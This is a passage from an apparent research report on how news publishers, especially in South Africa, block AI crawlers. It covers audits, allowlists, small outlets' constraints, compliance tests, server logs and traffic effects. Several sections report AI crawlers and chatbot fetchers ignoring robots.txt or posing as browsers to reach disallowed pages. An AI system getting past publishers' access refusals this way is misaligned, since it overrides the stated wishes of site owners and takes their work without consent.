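Studies of big publishers leave out most kinds of site on the South African list. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, report that about 75% of top publishers blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Even the smallest of the 30 newspaper sites in their main sample had about 448,000 visits a day. The Reuters Institute's study covered only sites that were among the most popular in their country. Among these, 32% of sites reaching at least 20% of online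 news users blocked Google-Extended, compared with 22% of sites reaching under 10%. The difference in blocking OpenAI was much smaller.

The averages in the table cannot show whether South African publishers lag behind those in the north, because they compare South African sites of every size with some of the largest sites elsewhere. A fair test would compare the 15 most widely used sites in South Africa with the 15 most widely used in, say, Germany, on the same day and with the same list of crawlers. Adami's 2023 check came close to that, and in its tiny sample South Africa matched the UK.

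Brazil is a better comparison because the same project made the same count there within about a month of its first South African count. The fourfold gap between the two countries is also too wide for a small difference between the lists to explain. South African news sites probably block AI crawlers more often than Brazilian ones, but the size of the gap depends on how many large publishers each list contains.

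### Closed unless approved

In 2026 several of the largest publishers switched from listing the crawlers they block to listing the ones they allow. In May, Dow Jones began disallowing all bots by default on its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch (Deck, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, Nieman Lab, 2026). The Journal's list of exceptions has more than 60 names, including search engines and three OpenAI crawlers. The OpenAI crawlers are allowed because Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones said the change signals to others that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access".

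Reuters and Time also switched to lists of approved bots in May, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Reuters allows bots that bring it licensing income or readers, support its advertising, or keep the site working. Time allows about 70 bots. The Atlantic had made the switch in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. did so at the start of 2026.

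People Inc. enforces its list with hard blocks as well as robots.txt. When it changed over, the number of user agents it refused rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, which suggests how many a conventional blocklist leaves out. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* puts publishers' average coverage of known AI scrapers at 21%. Known Agents sells bot-control tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that publishers' lists are incomplete.

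Deck cites the same company's finding that only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default. Many of these roughly 20 sites belong to News Corp, including The Times and The Sun in Britain and The Australian, so the number of owners that have made this choice is even smaller.

Blocking also takes preparation. Reuters monitored bots for two years to learn which ones it could block without losing revenue. When People Inc. introduced blocking, it broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the services involved check an article's links before sending it out.

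These files will make future audits harder to interpret. FT Strategies correctly recorded that The Wall Street Journal allows OpenAI's crawlers, but the Journal refuses every AI crawler it has not approved. If the South African auditors ignore wildcard rules, a publisher that replaced its blocklist with a list like the Journal's would lower the national blocking rate, even though its rules had become stricter.

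## Why small publishers block less

Refusing GPTBot takes two lines in a text file and costs nothing, yet Whitehead's headline calls the South African sites that block AI crawlers "the Ones That Can Afford To". The auditors say small publishers block less because they lack money and technical skill and depend on Google and other platforms. According to Davis, Ompha Tshamano of the Media Leadership Think Tank stressed this dependence at the launch and said the structure of the market imposes the decision about blocking on publishers.

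South Africa's Competition Commission had given a similar explanation in its inquiry's provisional report in February 2025. The Press Council's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025) summarises the commission's reasons why most South African media had not blocked AI crawlers: publishers have to opt out, many don't know that they can, and they cannot risk losing search traffic from Google and Microsoft. The Citizen's *The impact AI, social media, Google search is having on news* quotes the commission's view that the country's news media appear "either ill-informed or ill-equipped" to protect their content. Advice would help an ill-informed publisher and a different web host might help an ill-equipped one, but neither would help a publisher that is afraid of losing readers.

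### Knowing that the option exists

The most detailed evidence on awareness of robots.txt comes from a survey of 203 artists who share their work online, reported in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Of these artists, 119 (59%) had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, 113 of the 119 understood the basic idea, and three-quarters of those said they would probably use robots.txt.

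Of the 38 artists who had their own websites and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had never used it to restrict crawlers. The reason they gave most often was that they didn't know how.

The survey may overstate how much artists in general know. Its participants were recruited through professional networks, and 83% had already done something to protect their work from AI. Artists this worried have probably looked harder than most for ways to keep AI companies out.

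Like small newsrooms, many artists work without technical staff and rely on a website that another company hosts. But news editors publish online every day and are more likely to have a web developer, or someone who looks after the site's search rankings and has come across robots.txt that way. More than half of the artists lived in North America, and Liu and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent all creators. The share of South African editors who have never heard of the file may therefore differ from the 59% found among artists. Still, the survey shows that people can object strongly to AI crawlers without knowing about the simplest way to refuse them.

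The South African evidence is less direct. *Navigating risks and rewards*, by Allen, Wasserman and Mbekela, found that most of the journalists it studied had received little or no formal training on AI. But the study is about how journalists use AI tools, and an untrained reporter may work for a publisher whose developer knows what GPTBot does.

Keeping a blocklist current takes more knowledge than starting one. Deck reports that Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, which could explain why a small newsroom blocks only a few of them. But the audit counted a site as blocking if it blocked even one crawler, so the number of bots cannot explain why a small newsroom was counted as not blocking.

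The commission's final report requires several AI companies to train publishers to use the companies' controls. If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, more small outlets should block crawlers after the training.

### Who controls the file

Some website owners cannot edit their robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues collected the addresses of 1,182 artists' websites from the directories of two American associations and found that most used one of eight hosting services. The researchers then opened accounts with each service to see what its customers could change.

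| Hosting service | What a customer can do | Artists' sites that disallow an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Wix (paid) | Edit robots.txt directly | 0% |
| Squarespace | Switch on a ready-made block against AI crawlers | 17% |
| Adobe Portfolio, Weebly | Disallow search engines only | 0% |
| ArtStation, Shopify, Wix (free) | Nothing | 0% |
| Carbonmade | Nothing, but the host disallows GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler for everyone | 100% |

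Whether artists' websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler depended more on the web host's default setting than on anything the artists did. Carbonmade blocked it by default for every customer. On Squarespace, where blocking takes one click, 49 of 293 artists had done so. No Wix user in the sample had edited their robots.txt file, and the researchers themselves found Wix's page for editing it confusing.

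ArtStation challenged every automated visitor with a test similar to a CAPTCHA, which gave its customers some protection that their files did not show.

Small South African publishers may have more control than these artists. Several of the services in the table specialise in portfolios or online shops, and a newsroom that publishes daily is more likely to use software that lets it edit the file. Researchers could check this for the 183 audited sites without an AI block by identifying their hosts from DNS records, the public entries that connect a domain name to a server, as Liu and colleagues did.

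Large groups can also manage their sites centrally. One person at a company like Caxton could add a rule to all its local papers' sites in an afternoon, whereas an independent paper has to find the time and skill to do this for a single site.

### Paying to block crawlers at the server

Server-level blocking can cost money, but that cannot explain the gap in the audit, because the auditors counted only robots.txt rules. Large publishers that pay for good bot protection might see little reason to edit robots.txt as well, which would lower the audit's blocking rate. Liu and colleagues tested the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024 and found that 1,433 refused two of Anthropic's crawlers at the server. Only 35 of those also named the crawlers in robots.txt.

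Price matters more to how well a small publisher can protect its articles, and it has fallen. Cloudflare offers even its free customers a one-click block against AI bots. Cloudflare did not publish a list of the bots it blocks, but when Liu and colleagues tried the setting on their own site, it stopped 17 AI user agents. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, only 107 (5.7%) had switched it on. Few sites of that size lack money or technical staff, so price probably didn't stop them. Cloudflare changed its default in July 2025, and uptake may be much higher now.

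Cloudflare gives newsrooms more advanced tools through Project Galileo, a charitable programme that began in 2014 and covers more than 3,000 organisations in 125 countries. Day and Woolbright explain that one tool, Bot Management, analyses traffic to separate useful bots from harmful ones. Another, AI Crawl Control, shows publishers which companies' crawlers visit their sites and what they read, and lets publishers allow or block each crawler. A local newspaper could use it to block crawlers that collect training data while admitting those that might send it readers.

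An independent community paper in South Africa appears to qualify for the programme, but a local paper owned by a large commercial group may not. Members don't pay, but someone at the paper still has to hear about the programme, apply, and route the site's traffic through Cloudflare.

### The fear of losing readers

The auditors' point about dependence on Google is convincing for one crawler, Googlebot. Paula Fray, a member of the inquiry's panel, told Daily Maverick (2025) that publishers could not leave Google's AI summaries without leaving its search index, which "would eliminate all search traffic". Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that publishers are far less likely to disallow Googlebot than other crawlers, and attributes this to the readers that search brings. Cloudflare has an interest in this finding because it is campaigning for Google to separate its crawlers, but FT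 Strategies' sample of large publishers also supports the point.

The argument doesn't apply to GPTBot, ClaudeBot or Google-Extended, because blocking them doesn't affect a site's place in Google Search. Even a small paper that gets most of its readers from Google could therefore block all three, as many large publishers do.

Dependence on Google can still discourage a small publisher from blocking AI crawlers if it misunderstands which crawler does what. An editor who has read that blocking AI may reduce search traffic, and has nobody to ask, has good reason not to block. This fear comes largely from a lack of information, and a page of accurate advice might remove it. Other publishers may worry about losing the few visits that chatbots send them, or about side effects of blocking, which studies of large publishers have tried to measure.

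It is also unclear how much search traffic the smallest outlets have to lose. CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewed small South African news and information providers and found that they prioritise social media for distribution. Events and sponsorship are a main source of their revenue, and many still cannot pay their bills. An outlet that reaches its readers mainly through social media would lose less if Google sent it fewer readers than a large news site with years of searchable articles would. The auditors do mention "other platforms", but blocking OpenAI's crawler has no obvious effect on a publisher's reach on Facebook.

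In June 2026, a month after the audit's count, the UK's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews for British users, as Fortune (2026) reported. Because the order covers only British users, it does little for a paper whose readers live in Limpopo.

### What refusing would gain a small publisher

A publisher's size affects what it gains from blocking as well as what it loses. Dow Jones can block crawlers as a first step towards negotiations, because it has journalism that AI companies will pay for. OpenAI is unlikely to approach a weekly paper that serves one town. The commission argued in its provisional report that restricting access would put South African media in a better position to negotiate. That is plausible for publishers acting together, but much less so for one small paper.

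Liu and colleagues' data on popular websites of all kinds suggest that motive affects blocking even among well-resourced sites. By late 2024, between 12% and 14% of the sites consistently among the world's top 5,000 disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the others in the top 100,000. Every site in both groups had a robots.txt file throughout the two-year study, and the researchers regard them all as well resourced. The researchers suggest that the biggest sites blocked more because they valued their content more.

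A small publisher might still save money by blocking. *AI crawlers eat the news and publishers pay for it* (Halim, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW, describes an experiment at Tempo, an Indonesian news company where Halim heads research and development. When Tempo let AI bots crawl without explicit blocks, its infrastructure bills rose by about 20%. Many hosts charge for data transfer and server use, so a publisher pays each time a crawler downloads an article, even though the crawler never clicks on an advertisement.

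Halim does not say how much money was involved or how long the experiment lasted, and Tempo is seeking payment from AI companies. The 20% figure also comes from only one large publisher. A community paper on a fixed monthly plan may pay nothing extra until it reaches its data limit, although its site could slow down.

According to Known Agents figures reported by Deck, bots accounted for about 34% of page views across more than 5,000 randomly selected websites over 90 days, and about 29% of those bots were related to AI. If AI bots made the same share of bot page views, they accounted for about a tenth of all page views, which would matter to a publisher whose host charges by volume. Halim says small newsrooms have "little to no" IT capability, so they may not know which visitors are increasing their hosting bill.

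### The case for staying open

Some publishers have the web developers to block AI crawlers easily but choose not to. Fox News, The Independent and Politico were among the large publishers that blocked none of the crawlers in Press Gazette's analysis.

A small publisher may have good reasons to allow AI crawlers. People increasingly ask chatbots about the news. If the only paper in a town blocks every AI crawler, a resident who asks a chatbot why the water is off may get an answer from a worse source, or no useful answer. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that misinformation sites rarely block AI crawlers, so if many reliable publishers do, chatbots could be left with a less reliable selection of sources. The commission was also concerned that chatbots would favour foreign publishers with licensing deals over South African ones. A South African paper that blocks the chatbots' crawlers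 becomes even harder to find in their answers.

Small publishers that write in African languages have another reason to allow AI crawlers. GIBS's *CTRL+J Africa Conference Report* (2025) describes thousands of African languages as largely invisible to mainstream AI systems. Written Tshivenda and Xitsonga are scarce online compared with English, so a newspaper in either language could noticeably improve how well a model serves the newspaper's own readers. Outlets funded by grants, events and sponsorship also lose less than those that sell advertising when people read their reporting in a chatbot.

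A publisher can get most of these benefits without admitting every crawler, since a paper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. Only the argument about language depends on AI training, and publishers can supply training text by agreement. Wahyu Dhyatmika, who chairs Indonesia's association of online media, told the GIBS conference that Indonesia was experimenting with local-language models in partnership with publishers. Such agreements require a willing AI developer and somebody to negotiate, and a small South African paper may have neither. Complete openness is therefore easiest to justify for a non-profit outlet that publishes in an under-represented language, while an English-language site that depends on advertising has less to gain from it.

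### Choice or neglect

A rule explicitly allowing AI crawlers would show that a site is open to them by choice rather than through neglect, but such rules are rare. Among roughly 40,000 popular websites, Liu and colleagues found only 79 with a rule specifically allowing GPTBot. Some had licensing deals with OpenAI, some were shops that may have wanted customers, and some were misinformation sites that may have wanted to influence the models.

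Old copies of the files would show some publishers' decisions. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of those popular sites removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot, many of them after their owners signed deals with OpenAI. If archived copies showed that a South African paper had blocked GPTBot in 2024 and later removed the rule, the paper would almost certainly be allowing the crawler on purpose. A file that nobody has changed since 2019 would suggest neglect, but the editor might have discussed AI crawlers last year and decided to leave it unchanged.

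Only the publishers can settle such cases. A survey could ask the editors of the 183 sites whether they had heard of robots.txt, who can change it, whether anyone had discussed AI crawlers, and what share of their readers comes from Google. Interviews would show whether they know that GPTBot and Googlebot are separate. Researchers would need to check the answers against each site's robots.txt file and host, since an editor who had never thought about the question might describe the result as deliberate.

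People's stated intentions are also a weak guide to what they do. Three-quarters of the artists who learned about robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' survey said they would probably use it, but in a separate group of Squarespace customers, only 17% had clicked the button to block AI crawlers. Researchers could get stronger evidence from a trial that offered a randomly chosen half of the small outlets free help with their robots.txt files, including a clear explanation that blocking GPTBot does not affect Google Search. If many more outlets in that half then blocked AI crawlers than in the other half, a lack of knowledge or help had been holding them back. If most declined the offer, the auditors would have to take more seriously the possibility that small outlets allow crawlers on purpose.

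## Do AI crawlers obey? Tests, server logs and publishers' reports

The big AI companies' training crawlers have mostly obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them, but many of the programs that fetch pages for chatbot users have not. A newspaper that disallows GPTBot can expect it not to crawl its site, but ChatGPT's users may still get the newspaper's articles by another route.

### Tests on websites built for the purpose

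Liu and colleagues built two small websites and logged every request to them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled so that crawlers would find them. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open pages on the sites, to test their fetchers.

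| Crawler | What it did |
|---|---|
| GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent, Common Crawl's CCBot | Obeyed robots.txt |
| ByteDance's Bytespider | Requested robots.txt, then ignored it |
| ChatGPT-User | Obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT for a page, but made one unexplained visit without checking the file |
| Meta's AI assistant | Obeyed |
| 23 fetchers run by other companies for apps inside ChatGPT | One obeyed, 20 never requested the file, one rarely did, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug |

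Liu and colleagues found the apps in the last row by going through the 5,000 most popular in a directory of ChatGPT apps. Outside developers make these apps, so a user may bring an article into ChatGPT through a fetcher that OpenAI doesn't run and the publisher has never heard of.

Meta's crawlers obeyed the rules, but its assistant did not use Meta-ExternalFetcher, the name that Meta's documentation had led the researchers to expect. It used two other names, both of which Meta also used for collecting training data. A publisher that disallowed only Meta-ExternalFetcher would therefore not have blocked the assistant, and no publisher could have refused training while admitting the assistant.

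The two test sites were obscure and held only a little text and a few pictures, so AI crawlers' operators had less reason to collect their content than a newspaper's archive. Of the 21 real crawlers on the researchers' list, 12 never visited, including PerplexityBot, so the test provides no evidence about them. The researchers also identified crawlers partly by the names they gave, so one that used an ordinary browser's name would have looked like a human visitor.

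A newer experiment avoids that problem by questioning chatbots. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler a different set of facts. For example, one crawler might read that an imaginary person named Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later says Alice comes from Los Angeles, its information probably came through the second crawler. The researchers put ten such details on each site, because a single match could be a coincidence, and asked 18 chatbots about them.

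Many of the chatbots had obtained pages through programs that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Chatbots also often repeated details that the sites had given only to search engines' crawlers, which in some cases contradicted what the companies say about their own systems. This is a serious problem for a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers, because nearly all newspapers must still admit search engines, and a chatbot can use articles from a search engine's index without sending a crawler to the newspaper's site.

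Seiden and colleagues also tried adding robots.txt rules and taking sites offline. Neither did much to keep a site's content out of chatbots' answers once somebody had indexed it. The crawlers may still have obeyed the rules, because a Disallow line bars a crawler from fetching a page but doesn't require anyone to delete existing copies. In tests that TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported in 2025, ChatGPT kept a page for 30 minutes and Claude for more than 16 days. If an editor blocks Anthropic's crawler and finds an older story in Claude a few days later, Claude may be using a copy made before the block.

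### What server logs show

Server logs from news sites cover far more visits than an experiment can, but the largest published collection comes from TollBit, which has a stake in the results. TollBit builds systems that let publishers charge AI crawlers (Pachal, 2026, *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*), so the more unpaid access publishers see, the more reason they have to become its customers.

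For its report on the first half of 2026, TollBit analysed identified AI bots from 40 operators across 3,906 publishers, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. On European sites, about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. TollBit also found that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, from the search company You.com, each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

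TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, so that bot's bypasses are consistent with its published policy. Bytespider's result is more troubling, and it matches what Liu and colleagues, who unlike TollBit had nothing to sell, saw on their own sites.

A bot can also have few recorded bypasses in these logs because few sites disallow it. PPC Land points out that a bot can't violate a rule nobody has written, so a new fetcher may appear compliant only because few publishers know its name. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Anthropic's chatbot, compared with 26% in North America.

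In earlier TollBit reports, the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports a later average of about 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. Some crawlers may have become less obedient, but the share would also rise if they behaved the same and more sites disallowed them. If ChatGPT-User fetched 1,000 articles a day from 100 newspapers, and the number of newspapers disallowing it grew from five to 40, its bypasses would multiply with no change in what it fetched. The 15% for 2026 covers only page fetchers on European sites, so it isn't evidence that obedience has recovered.

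Logs also contain errors, because some requests come from impostors using a known crawler's name. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, found that nearly 2.4% of requests under the name PerplexityBot were fraudulent, the highest rate for any crawler it examined. That share is small, but it could matter more in a count of sites, because a single false request is enough to add a site to the count. Crawlers disguised as browsers cause the opposite error, because they are not counted as AI bots.

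A crawler can also appear to disobey because the publisher made a mistake. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining robots.txt* that the file covers only the exact host it sits on, so every subdomain needs its own. If a newspaper disallows GPTBot on its main site but keeps its archive on a subdomain with no robots.txt file of its own, GPTBot visits in the archive's logs are not violations.

A server log records what a crawler fetched, but it cannot show whether the company then trained a model on the article. Compliance with the common training opt-out announced in October 2026 will be just as hard to check.

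### When a user asks for the page

OpenAI defends ChatGPT-User on the grounds that a person starts each visit. Perplexity says the same about its fetcher, Perplexity-User, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. But Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including the one that fetches pages for users.

*We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, gives a good example in favour of OpenAI's view. The writer gives an AI tool a draft and the news articles the draft discusses, then asks whether the draft treats them fairly. The tool won't read stories from The New York Times or NBC News, even though the writer has chosen each article and isn't training anything. It is hard to see why a person may open a page in a browser but may not have software read the same page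 on request.

Many fetches are less like reading, though. When a resident of Polokwane asks ChatGPT why the water is off, the software picks the pages, and the resident may never learn which newspaper sent a reporter to the municipality. Cloudflare bases its own policy on advertising. It reasons that a publisher that puts an advertisement on a page meant a person to see it, and that a bot reading the page instead defeats that purpose.

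The comparison with a browser is fair when the user named the page, but weak when the software chose it. Publishers can't use robots.txt to treat the two kinds of visit differently, because both use the name ChatGPT-User.

OpenAI also can't claim that obeying robots.txt is impractical, because ChatGPT-User did so in the November 2024 test. It requested the file, found that the site had disallowed it, and left. The company changed its documentation 13 months later. Whether a fetcher obeys is a product decision, and an assistant is less useful if it can't open a page its user asks for.

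A publisher that blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. Search Engine Journal observes that such sites have given up their visibility in ChatGPT's search answers in return for a control that has a written exception.

### Bay City News and blocking at the server

Bay City News, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area, is closer in size to many South African outlets than the publishers in most studies are. In *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, published on its website Local News Matters in November, Nakashima (2026) reported that the newsroom had since found a way to block the bots.

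The organisation first struggled to detect the bots. Google Analytics, which many newsrooms use to count readers, records a visit when a script runs in the visitor's browser, so it misses crawlers that download a page's text without running the script. The organisation's development team, Bay City News Labs, planned to move its monitoring to the hosting level, where every request is visible, and then work with Newspack, a publishing platform for news sites, and Cloudflare to decide which bots to admit. An editor in Limpopo who looks for GPTBot in Google Analytics will likewise find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that it has never visited the site.

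The plan depended on software and on Bay City News Labs' staff, who included developers to run tests, product managers to draw up the work, and a revenue team to look for ways to earn money from it. Cloudflare's charitable programme can waive the licence fee for a small newsroom, but it doesn't provide those staff.

The Atlantic, a much larger publisher, also found the work hard to do alone. It adopted Cloudflare's blocking tool three weeks after the tool launched and used a spreadsheet to track which crawlers visited and which of them brought readers or subscribers. Nicholas Thompson, its chief executive, told Digiday that AI companies were difficult to follow because they use third-party scrapers and automated browsers. He and a colleague still meet every week to discuss what the bots are doing. The National Association of Broadcasters' *AI Bot Blocking* (2026), a guide for American stations,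 lists the same burdens, including maintaining blocking systems and telling legitimate crawlers from malicious ones.

Blocking at the server stops many crawlers that give their real names. In July 2026 HasData, a company that sells web-scraping services, requested pages from publishers' sites from one internet address under two identities. The sites served the page 83.8% of the time when HasData identified itself as a browser and 54.2% of the time when it identified itself as GPTBot. Some servers may have detected that the GPTBot request was fake and would have let the real GPTBot in, but the gap of almost 30 percentage points is large.

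HasData also found that 39.5% of the sites that disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt did nothing to enforce the ban, so they relied entirely on OpenAI to obey it. Judging by Liu and colleagues' test, robots.txt alone is fairly reliable against GPTBot but would not be against Bytespider.

A publisher's protection can also depend on which company delivers its pages. HasData reports that Fastly blocks AI crawlers and Cloudflare sets them a challenge, while Amazon's CloudFront lets them through. Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that from 15 September it would block training crawlers and user-requested fetchers by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its network. Those fetchers include ChatGPT-User, to which robots.txt rules may not apply.

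In the same announcement, Cloudflare said that customers who chose to block training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including Googlebot and Bingbot. Existing customers could opt out in their settings. Small publishers that use this setting could inadvertently hurt their papers in Google Search, which blocking GPTBot in robots.txt does not do.

Server-level blocking is weakest against crawlers that conceal their identity. Pachal concludes that even well-resourced publishers can't keep every AI crawler out, and that they should fight over what happens after a bot gets in. He is probably right that a site anyone can read can't exclude every crawler. But blocking the crawlers that identify themselves would still help a publisher with more modest aims, such as keeping its articles out of OpenAI's next training run or reducing its hosting bill.

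### What a rule alone gives a South African publisher

None of these studies gives separate figures for South African sites. TollBit compares Europe with North America and found that crawlers ignored European publishers' rules more often. Digiday reports that no one is sure why. The two regions' results differ enough that applying either to South Africa would be risky. The South African figures that Davis cites from the Competition Commission count people who reached news sites from chatbots, not requests from crawlers. Publishers and their hosting companies should have the missing data in their server logs, for as long as they keep them.

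The crawlers are mostly the same programs everywhere, so the tests still offer some guidance. If a community paper in Limpopo disallows GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot and does nothing else, all three will probably stop collecting its new articles within a day or so. The paper will also have a dated record of its refusal. The rule won't recover anything the crawlers have already taken, and it won't stop Bytespider, crawlers that pose as browsers, or chatbots that find the paper through a search engine's index. ChatGPT may still open an article when a user's question calls for it, even if the paper also disallows ChatGPT-User.

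Blocking AI crawlers takes a few minutes and is reasonable if a newspaper wants to refuse training. It is a poor way to keep journalism out of chatbots' answers, which are more likely than training to draw readers away from the newspaper.

At the audit's launch, Michael Markovitz said that "every South African publisher is exposed". This is true in the sense he meant, because a crawler can ignore News24's robots.txt file as easily as a small newsletter's, but it overstates what happens to publishers' articles. GPTBot can take everything from a site that has no rule against it, but will probably take nothing more from a site that disallows it. Both sites are about equally exposed to Bytespider, unless one of them also blocks it at the server.

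## What blocking does to a publisher's traffic

Large news sites lost about 7% of their weekly visits soon after blocking AI crawlers, according to the latest estimate by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers Business School and Ron Berman of the Wharton School. Their first estimate was 23%. Both are for sites like CNN and The New York Times, and the researchers found no such loss among smaller publishers. For a small South African paper that depends on search, blocking Googlebot is much riskier than blocking GPTBot.

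### Comparing publishers that blocked at different times

*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) tracked 30 large sites. It used archived robots.txt files to find the month in which each site first disallowed one of OpenAI's crawlers, and estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb for each site's daily visits.

Publishers that never block AI crawlers may differ from those that do, so the researchers compared only sites that eventually blocked them. Sites that had not yet blocked served as controls for those that had. Suppose a newspaper blocks GPTBot in August and its monthly visits fall from 100 million to 90 million. Over the same period, visits to a newspaper that won't block until November fall from 100 million to 97 million. The first newspaper would probably have had a similar 3% decline without the block, so the estimated effect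 of blocking is a loss of about 7%.

Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It works only if the two newspapers' traffic would have moved in parallel without blocking. Zhao and Berman found no sign that traffic at the two groups of sites was diverging before the blocks, which supports that assumption but does not prove it.

In the December 2025 version, blocking reduced total visits by 23%, with an uncertainty range of about 16% to 30%. SimilarWeb's totals may include bots, so part of that drop could be the blocked bots themselves. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with data from Comscore, which records desktop browsing by a panel of American households. Human visits fell by 14%, with a wider uncertainty range of 2.5% to 24%.

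In April 2026 Zhao and Berman revised the paper and retitled it *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. They now use weekly visits from three separately built traffic datasets and end their analysis before May 2024, when Google launched AI Overviews. The traffic loss of roughly 7% appears within six weeks of blocking, as PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* (2026) reports. The household data also suggest a loss, but the estimate is imprecise.

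After about 20 weeks, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Readers may have come back. The researchers may also have had too few sites left to use as controls, because most of the top publishers had blocked AI crawlers by the end of 2023.

### Smaller publishers

The first version also covered the 500 news publishers with the most visits in the Comscore panel. Here the results split by size:

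| Panel visits per day | Estimated change in human visits after blocking | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more (the largest sites) | 9% fall | 4% to 15% fall |
| 1 to 10 (ranked 34th to 164th) | 60% rise | 46% to 76% rise |
| Fewer than 1 | 26% rise | 22% fall to 104% rise |

The visits in the first column are those of panel members, so the sites' real audiences are far larger.

It is hard to see how blocking crawlers with two lines in a text file could bring a newspaper 60% more readers. Something else must have raised traffic at the mid-sized sites around the time they blocked, and the method wrongly counted that rise as an effect of blocking. Something else could likewise have lowered traffic at the largest sites. The April version no longer depends on this result, and finds no drop in traffic among sites ranked 101st to 500th.

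Playwire's *The Real Cost of Blocking AI* reports that Raptive, which manages more than 6,000 publishers' sites, also found no statistically significant loss of traffic at sites that blocked one or more AI bots, compared with the rest, from June 2024 to May 2025. Many of those sites are probably closer in size to a South African community paper than CNN is. But this is one advertising company's account of another's data, and without the margin of error readers cannot tell whether Raptive would have detected a 7% loss.

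### What could bias the estimates

Publishers chose when to block, which is the main weakness of Zhao and Berman's comparison. A newspaper that disallowed GPTBot in August 2023 might have tightened its paywall that month, or cut its spending on promotion. The researchers could rule out one such coincidence, a change to search crawlers' access, by checking what else each publisher changed in robots.txt at the time. Apart from rules for other AI crawlers, they found only minor changes at five sites, such as new entries for archive crawlers, and none affected Googlebot or Bingbot.

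Seasonal changes in traffic also make the effect of blocking harder to measure. Five of the 30 sites, including ESPN and CBS Sports, cover sport, and their traffic follows the sporting season. If a sports site blocked AI crawlers in the autumn and was compared with general newspapers, the American football season could hide a loss of traffic or make one appear where there was none.

The size of the effect also needs an explanation. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers who block crawlers appear less often in AI-generated answers, so fewer people come across their names. But they acknowledge that their study period came before AI search products were widely adopted. Chatbots sent publishers little traffic even in 2025, so the loss of chatbot links can hardly explain a 7% fall in a big newspaper's visits by early 2024. The estimate gives large publishers a reason to watch their traffic after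 blocking, but it is a poor guide to what other publishers should expect.

### Why a page stays in AI Overviews

A newspaper that disallows Google-Extended can still appear in AI Overviews because of how Google produces them.

Suppose a community paper in Limpopo reports on a burst water main. Googlebot fetches the article, and Google adds it to its search index. When someone in Polokwane searches for news about the water supply, Google lists links to relevant pages from that index. It may also give some of those pages to an AI model, which uses them to write a summary that appears above the links.

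Disallowing Google-Extended does not stop any of those steps. It prevents Google from grounding answers in the newspaper's story in the Gemini apps, but not in AI Overviews, which are part of Search. Google does tell publishers to use Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models that write the Overviews. A newspaper can therefore keep its story out of a model's training while the model still uses that story to answer a question.

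Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of Google's AI Overviews had to give up something in ordinary Search. It could add a noindex tag to a page, which removes the page from Google Search altogether. It could also use the older controls on the extracts shown under search results, which apply to AI Overviews too, as Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains. One of these, the nosnippet tag, keeps the link but removes the text that might have persuaded someone to click on it. Publishers had complained since at least October 2025 that keeping out of AI features reduced their normal search visibility, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

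| What the publisher does | Page in AI Overviews | Page in ordinary Search |
|---|---|---|
| Disallows Google-Extended | Stays | Stays |
| Adds a nosnippet tag | Google can't use its text | Stays, without an extract |
| Adds a noindex tag | Disappears | Disappears |
| Disallows Googlebot | Google can't read new versions | Google can't read new versions |
| Uses the new Search generative AI control | Disappears | Stays |

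### The British order

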